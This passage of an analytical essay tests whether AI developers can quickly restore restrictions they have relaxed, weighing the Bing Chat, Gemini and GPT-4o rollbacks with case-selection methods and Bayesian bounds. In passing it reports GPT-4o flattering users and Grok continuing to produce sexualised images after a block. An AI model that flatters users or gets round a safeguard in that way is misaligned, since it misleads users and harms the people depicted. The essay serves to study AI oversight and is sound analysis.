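The second premise mostly fails, because only OpenAI went back to an earlier version, and that version already flattered users too much. But the argument still works without it, because a company that can invent a new limit in days should be able to reimpose one it has already designed at least as fast. The argument then depends on whether the three cases are a fair sample and whether deliberate relaxations resemble them.

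### Three out of three

Suppose someone had drawn the three cases at random from a long list of troublesome releases. Let r be the share of all such releases that end in a quick reversal. The chance of drawing three reversals in a row is r³, so the lowest rate that would still produce this result one time in twenty is:

r = 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.37

Three reversals in three cases are consistent with a true reversal rate as low as 37% (a one-sided 95% bound). At that rate, fewer than half of troublesome releases would end in a quick reversal.

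Surgeons face the reverse problem when a new operation has gone well every time so far. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* restates a rule that the statistician Hanley published in 1983. If none of n patients has had a complication, surgeons can be 95% confident that the risk is at most about 3/n. After 300 operations, that limit is 1%. After three, the rule gives 100%, which rules out nothing, though the exact calculation gives 63%.

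Some software would report a wider range. GraphPad's *The meaning of 95% confidence when the numerator is zero* explains that its program leaves a 2.5% chance of error on the one side where error is possible, so its "95%" interval gives 97.5% confidence. At that confidence level, the rate of quick reversals could be as low as 29%.

O'Reilly's *Case Summary* notes that these methods also require independent events with a constant probability. Both conditions are doubtful here, because OpenAI had watched Microsoft and Google take public criticism and survive it, and capping conversations is a different kind of decision from replacing a whole model. If the three cases were so closely linked that they amounted to one, the lower bound would fall to 5%. It would take 29 independent reversals in a row to raise the bound to 90%.

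The 37% figure is a lower bound and shouldn't be treated as the best estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that cautious bounds can backfire when people use them in later calculations. They recommend a Bayesian approach, which starts from a prior (a stated belief about the rate before seeing the cases) and updates it. If every rate from 0 to 100% seems equally likely at first, three reversals out of three give an expected rate of 80%. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice for assuming little, gives 88%.

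Winkler and colleagues point out that such priors can give conflicting results, and prefer priors that include what is already known. Companies have obvious reasons to remove an embarrassing fault, so a high estimate for faults is reasonable. Much less is known about relaxations that companies chose, and three repaired faults don't provide that knowledge.

### A list that contains only reversals

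These three cases are famous as rollbacks because the companies reversed course quickly, so they are not a random sample. In a list limited to quick reversals, all three cases would be quick whether the true rate of quick reversal were 5% or 95%, so the list can't help anyone choose between those rates.

Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, shows how badly choosing cases by their outcome can mislead. Scholars who wanted to explain rapid economic growth often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had tightly controlled workers, and many of the scholars concluded that repressing labour helped growth. When Geddes scored labour repression in a much larger set of developing countries, including slow-growing ones, the relationship disappeared. Repression accounted for only about 7% of the variation in growth, and the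 slope was slightly negative.

People who study only the successes have, in Geddes' words, "half the information needed". Someone who studies only quick reversals will notice that the companies ran their own servers and were getting bad press. To find out whether those conditions produce reversals, they also have to look at companies that met both conditions and did not roll back their models.

How much this selection bias matters depends on the question. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, note that disputes over selection bias are often about what the outcome is and what the right comparison would be. If the question is how fast a company can act once it has decided to, the three cases are fairer evidence, because companies that never decided to act don't belong in the comparison. The list still favours the fastest, though. If the question is whether a company would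 decide to restore a limit it had chosen to drop, the companies that did nothing are the most worth studying.

Cases picked for their outcome are also useful for testing whether a condition is necessary. Levy (2008), in *Case Studies*, explains that only a case where the outcome occurs without the condition can refute the claim that it is necessary. A quick fix doesn't require an earlier version to return to, since Microsoft imposed its cap without one. Public outcry isn't necessary either, since OpenAI's own monitoring led it to roll back an o4-mini update in June 2025. Control of the servers may still be necessary, at least for technical fixes, because every quick one described so far involved a hosted model.

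Choosing a few cases at random would not solve the problem. *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research* (Seawright and Gerring, 2008) warns that very small random samples cause serious problems of their own. It would be better to list every relaxation that developers announced in a given year before knowing how any of them ended, and then follow them all.

### An easy test

Even a complete list of repaired faults would not test the fourth premise. Much of the discussion in political science about how far one can generalise from a few cases goes back to Harry Eckstein's idea of a crucial case, one that a theory "must closely fit" if anyone is to trust it. Gerring, in *Techniques for Choosing Cases*, describes two weaker versions that researchers use more often. In a most-likely case, everything points to the predicted outcome, so a failure damages the theory. In a least-likely case,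 nearly everything points the other way, so a success supports it.

Gerring's example of a least-likely case is a poor, isolated village in China that Lily Tsai studied. Tsai theorized that social solidarity leads to better local government. The village had solidarity but few other advantages, yet it had paved roads with drainage ditches, which were rare in rural China. Levy calls the reasoning a "Sinatra inference", after the song about New York, meaning that a theory that holds in such a hard case should hold anywhere.

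Bennett (2022), in *Drawing Contingent Generalizations from Case Studies*, writes that a theory's success in a most-likely case, where it was already expected to hold, has little effect on how widely one should apply it. Gerring borrows an illustration from two philosophers of science. You have little reason to be impressed if a soothsayer correctly predicts that you will meet a dark stranger, but you would have to reconsider if the soothsayer also gave the correct number of hairs on the stranger's head.

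Bing Chat, Gemini and GPT-4o were easy cases for the claim that developers can restore restrictions, because the companies disliked the behaviour, the changes were recent and the first fix was fairly simple. George and Bennett's *The Method of Structured, Focused Comparison* describes a "hoop test", which a theory must pass to remain plausible, though passing does little to confirm it. If Microsoft had been unable to shorten conversations on its own servers, nobody should have believed that developers could undo a deliberate relaxation. A hard test would be whether a company reverses a relaxation that is profitable, several years old and popular with customers.

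Rohlfing reports that Beach and Pedersen reject using most-likely and least-likely cases in research that traces causal mechanisms, the steps by which a cause produces its effect. But researchers can also generalise from the mechanism itself. Bennett contrasts a man voting for a candidate because she is his sister-in-law, a reason that explains very few votes, with Darwin's theory of selection, which came from a few bird species but applies to all living things.

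Two factors contributed to the rollbacks, and the first applies much more widely than the second. A company can change what its own servers run. This holds for any hosted model, whatever the reason for the change. The companies also wanted the behaviour gone, which is true of faults but not of relaxations a company still wants. Generalising from the rollbacks to such relaxations is the kind of step George and Bennett warn about, because the new cases differ from those studied in something already known to affect the outcome.

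### The same point in invented numbers

A Bayesian calculation shows how little three easy cases add. Let the general hypothesis be that developers can quickly restore restrictions of any kind, and the narrow hypothesis that they quickly reverse only unintended faults. Suppose that both seem equally likely at first, and that a quick repair of a fault has a probability of 0.9 if the general hypothesis is true and 0.8 if the narrow one is. All the numbers in this example are invented. After three quick repairs, the probability of the general hypothesis is:

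0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.8³) = 0.729 / 1.241 ≈ 0.59

The three cases raise it from 50% to 59%. Now add one deliberate relaxation that lasted, with a probability of 0.2 under the general hypothesis and 0.7 under the narrow one:

(0.729 × 0.2) / (0.729 × 0.2 + 0.512 × 0.7) = 0.146 / 0.504 ≈ 0.29

One case on which the hypotheses sharply disagree is stronger evidence than three on which they nearly agree. The narrow hypothesis is that companies fix their faults quickly, so lowering its 0.8 to 0.5 would misrepresent it, although the three repairs would then raise the probability of the general hypothesis to 85%.

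The eight deliberate relaxations between January 2024 and February 2026 could be added in the same way. Three still stand, and the companies reversed the other five in some form. If the probability of a quick restoration is 0.8 under the general hypothesis and 0.3 under the narrow one, the result depends almost entirely on how many of the five reversals count as restorations.

| Reversals counted as quick restorations | Relaxations counted as lasting | Probability of the general hypothesis |
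|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 82% |
| 4 | 4 | 32% |
| 3 | 5 | 5% |

A strict reading would probably count at most three of the eight cases as restorations. Grok's chatbot kept undressing people in images after xAI's block, and OpenAI never lifted its limit on erotica. The final percentages are far too precise, because the cases are neither independent nor randomly sampled. The table is more useful for showing that a small disagreement about what counts as restoration can reverse the conclusion.

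### Six features of the reversals

The fourth premise is easier to judge one feature at a time.

| Feature | Bing Chat | Gemini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the fault intended? | No | No, but Google chose the tuning behind it | No, but OpenAI chose the reward signal behind it |
| Cost of reversing | Long conversations, ten days after launch | Pictures of people, three weeks after launch | Better user ratings and more return visits, under a week old |
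| Earlier version at hand | No, Microsoft added a new cap | No, Google switched the feature off | Yes, from late March |
| Promises to customers or governments | None known | None known | None known |
| Visibility of harm | High, testers published the replies | High, users shared the pictures | High for the update, low for the drift before it |
| Who had to agree | Microsoft | Google | OpenAI |

The row on promises is the least certain, because a company might not publicise a commitment to a customer. But all three products were so new that few customers can have had contracts that depended on the behaviour in question.

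In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew one flattering version of GPT-4o but kept the one before it, which is the closest these cases come to a controlled comparison. Levy describes research designs that match cases as closely as possible, so that researchers can link a different outcome to the few things that differ. Both versions of GPT-4o flattered users, but OpenAI would have lost improvements it valued if it had also withdrawn the earlier one. The match isn't perfect, since the withdrawn version flattered users more.

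### A relaxation made in an emergency

In a hypothetical case, criminals are shutting down hospital computers across a country. The government asks a developer to let security teams use its best model without the classifiers that block work on software attacks, and the developer agrees. Six weeks later the attacks have stopped, and someone has to decide whether to turn the classifiers back on.

The people who approved this change had a good reason for it, whereas nobody at OpenAI had to defend flattery. To reverse the change, someone has to declare that the reason no longer applies, which is difficult because emergencies rarely have a clear end. If the unrestricted model helped the hospitals, people can cite that success as a reason to leave it unrestricted. Reversing the change also gets harder every week as security teams build the model into their work.

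Unlike Microsoft and Google, the developer knows in advance that it is loosening a restriction, so it can keep the old classifiers and rehearse switching them back on. This advantage shrinks if the developer releases a new model in the meantime, because the old classifiers may not work well with it. The advantage is even smaller if the developer removed the restriction by retraining the model.

Promises about access could make restrictions harder or easier to restore. A contract that guarantees access for a year would delay restoration. One that ends access after 30 days would bring back the old limit by default, so anyone who wanted to keep the looser version would have to argue for it. If the government runs its own copy on a closed network, the developer may be unable to change that copy at all.

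Harm would be much harder to see than in the three main cases. Anyone could see that something was wrong with Gemini's pictures. A criminal who misused the unrestricted model would damage a stranger's network, perhaps months later, and investigators might never learn which model had helped. The hospitals' recovery would be public, so the evidence would favour keeping the relaxation even if the harm outweighed the benefit.

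The government would probably also have to agree. It could resist restoring the limit if its own agencies found the looser model useful. It could also speed things up, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026 when its order led Anthropic to disable two models within hours. The government's response would depend largely on whether the officials in charge were the model's customers or worried about its misuse.

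### Whether rivals' conduct would matter

Competition probably had little effect on the three main reversals. No rival wanted to copy a chatbot that insulted people, so Microsoft lost no advantage by restraining one. Google did lose users who wanted pictures of people to its competitors for six months, which is some evidence that it would accept a loss of business. But the feature was free and only three weeks old at the time, so the loss was probably small.

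A deliberate relaxation is different if customers like it. When competitors offer the same thing, a company that restores its limit may lose customers without preventing much harm, because those customers can get the looser version elsewhere. The company has less to lose if competitors have kept their limits, but it still may not restore its own. Grok, for example, went on producing sexualised pictures that ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused to make.

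In an emergency, the most important customer may be a government that can change suppliers. OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement hours after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic. A developer that expects a rival to replace it so quickly has less reason to insist on the old limit, because it would lose the contract and the government would get an unrestricted model anyway. A rule that bound every supplier would remove much of this pressure.

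### The optimistic view

An optimist can accept most of this and still reasonably argue that companies can restore restrictions quickly. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI used three different methods (a cap, a feature switch and a full rollback), and each worked within days on a product with many users. The companies acted publicly and admitted mistakes, so embarrassment doesn't always stop a company from reversing course. Each reversal also gives staff practice, which should make the next one easier.

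The three cases are enough to disprove the claim that developers can't control a hosted model after release. Levy compares a single illustrative case to an existence proof in mathematics, which shows that something is possible but not how common it is. Zhang and colleagues rely on this kind of claim when they cite Google's pause as a precedent for suspending access to a model.

The argument about embarrassment is weaker, because the faults had already embarrassed the companies and the reversals brought relief. Undoing a deliberate relaxation, by contrast, means admitting that the decision was wrong. Two other cases give the optimist better evidence on this point than the three main ones. OpenAI admitted that it had rushed its Pentagon deal, and Anthropic admitted that it had misjudged Fable 5's hidden limit. Both companies had chosen what they then changed, although neither gave up much of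 what it wanted.

OpenAI's record somewhat supports the claim about practice. It built a test for sycophancy after the April 2025 rollback, and a few weeks later it caught the o4-mini problem through its own monitoring. But that monitoring may have existed before April, so the order of events doesn't prove that the company learned from its mistake. Google withdrew its Google Earth feature quickly in 2026, about as fast as it had paused Gemini's pictures of people in 2024, but it had again released an image tool with inadequate safeguards.

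Bennett also warns against picking out successful organisations and crediting their methods, because some do well by chance and later return to the average. Even if practice helps, these companies have mostly practised finding and removing behaviour they disliked, and have much less experience of giving up something profitable.

### The pessimistic view

A company can restore a restriction it loosened on purpose. xAI did so when it deleted its line about politically incorrect claims two days after Grok began using it. Gerring points out that a single case can refute a claim that allows no exceptions, so this one refutes the claim that such restrictions always stay loose. A defender of that claim could reply that xAI was only correcting an unwanted effect. But if every reversal is taken as proof that the company hadn't really wanted the change, no evidence could count against the claim.

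The milder claim that deliberate relaxations usually last is more plausible, but it needs the same scrutiny as the optimist's three cases. OpenAI ended its ban on military use, Google ended its weapons pledge and Anthropic ended its pledge to pause, and none of them has reversed the change. Three lasting relaxations out of three are consistent with a true rate as low as 37%, just as three reversals out of three are consistent with a reversal rate that low. A pessimist who cites only these cases has also picked them by their outcome. Of all eight relaxations, three lasted. Even if the eight were a random sample, the usual 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 9% to 76%.

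The three relaxations that lasted are also weak evidence about what the companies could do. Nobody in charge at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic is known to have tried and failed to restore the old rule. A company that is content with a relaxation will leave it in place, however easy or hard it would be to restore the limit. If the general hypothesis is only about ability, a lasting relaxation is about equally likely under both hypotheses, and the fall from 59% to 29% disappears. The fall is justified only if "can restore" includes being willing to restore.

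Some of the old limits were too broad, so a lasting relaxation isn't always a failure. Someone who argues that limits are hard to restore needs cases where relaxing a limit clearly caused harm, the company recognised the harm, and it still didn't restore the limit.

The GPT-4o case supports the pessimist's best argument, that people who benefit from a looser model will defend it. OpenAI knew of the model's risks to vulnerable users and still brought it back when paying users objected to its removal. But OpenAI later retired the model despite renewed protests, so users' attachment delayed the restriction but didn't prevent it.
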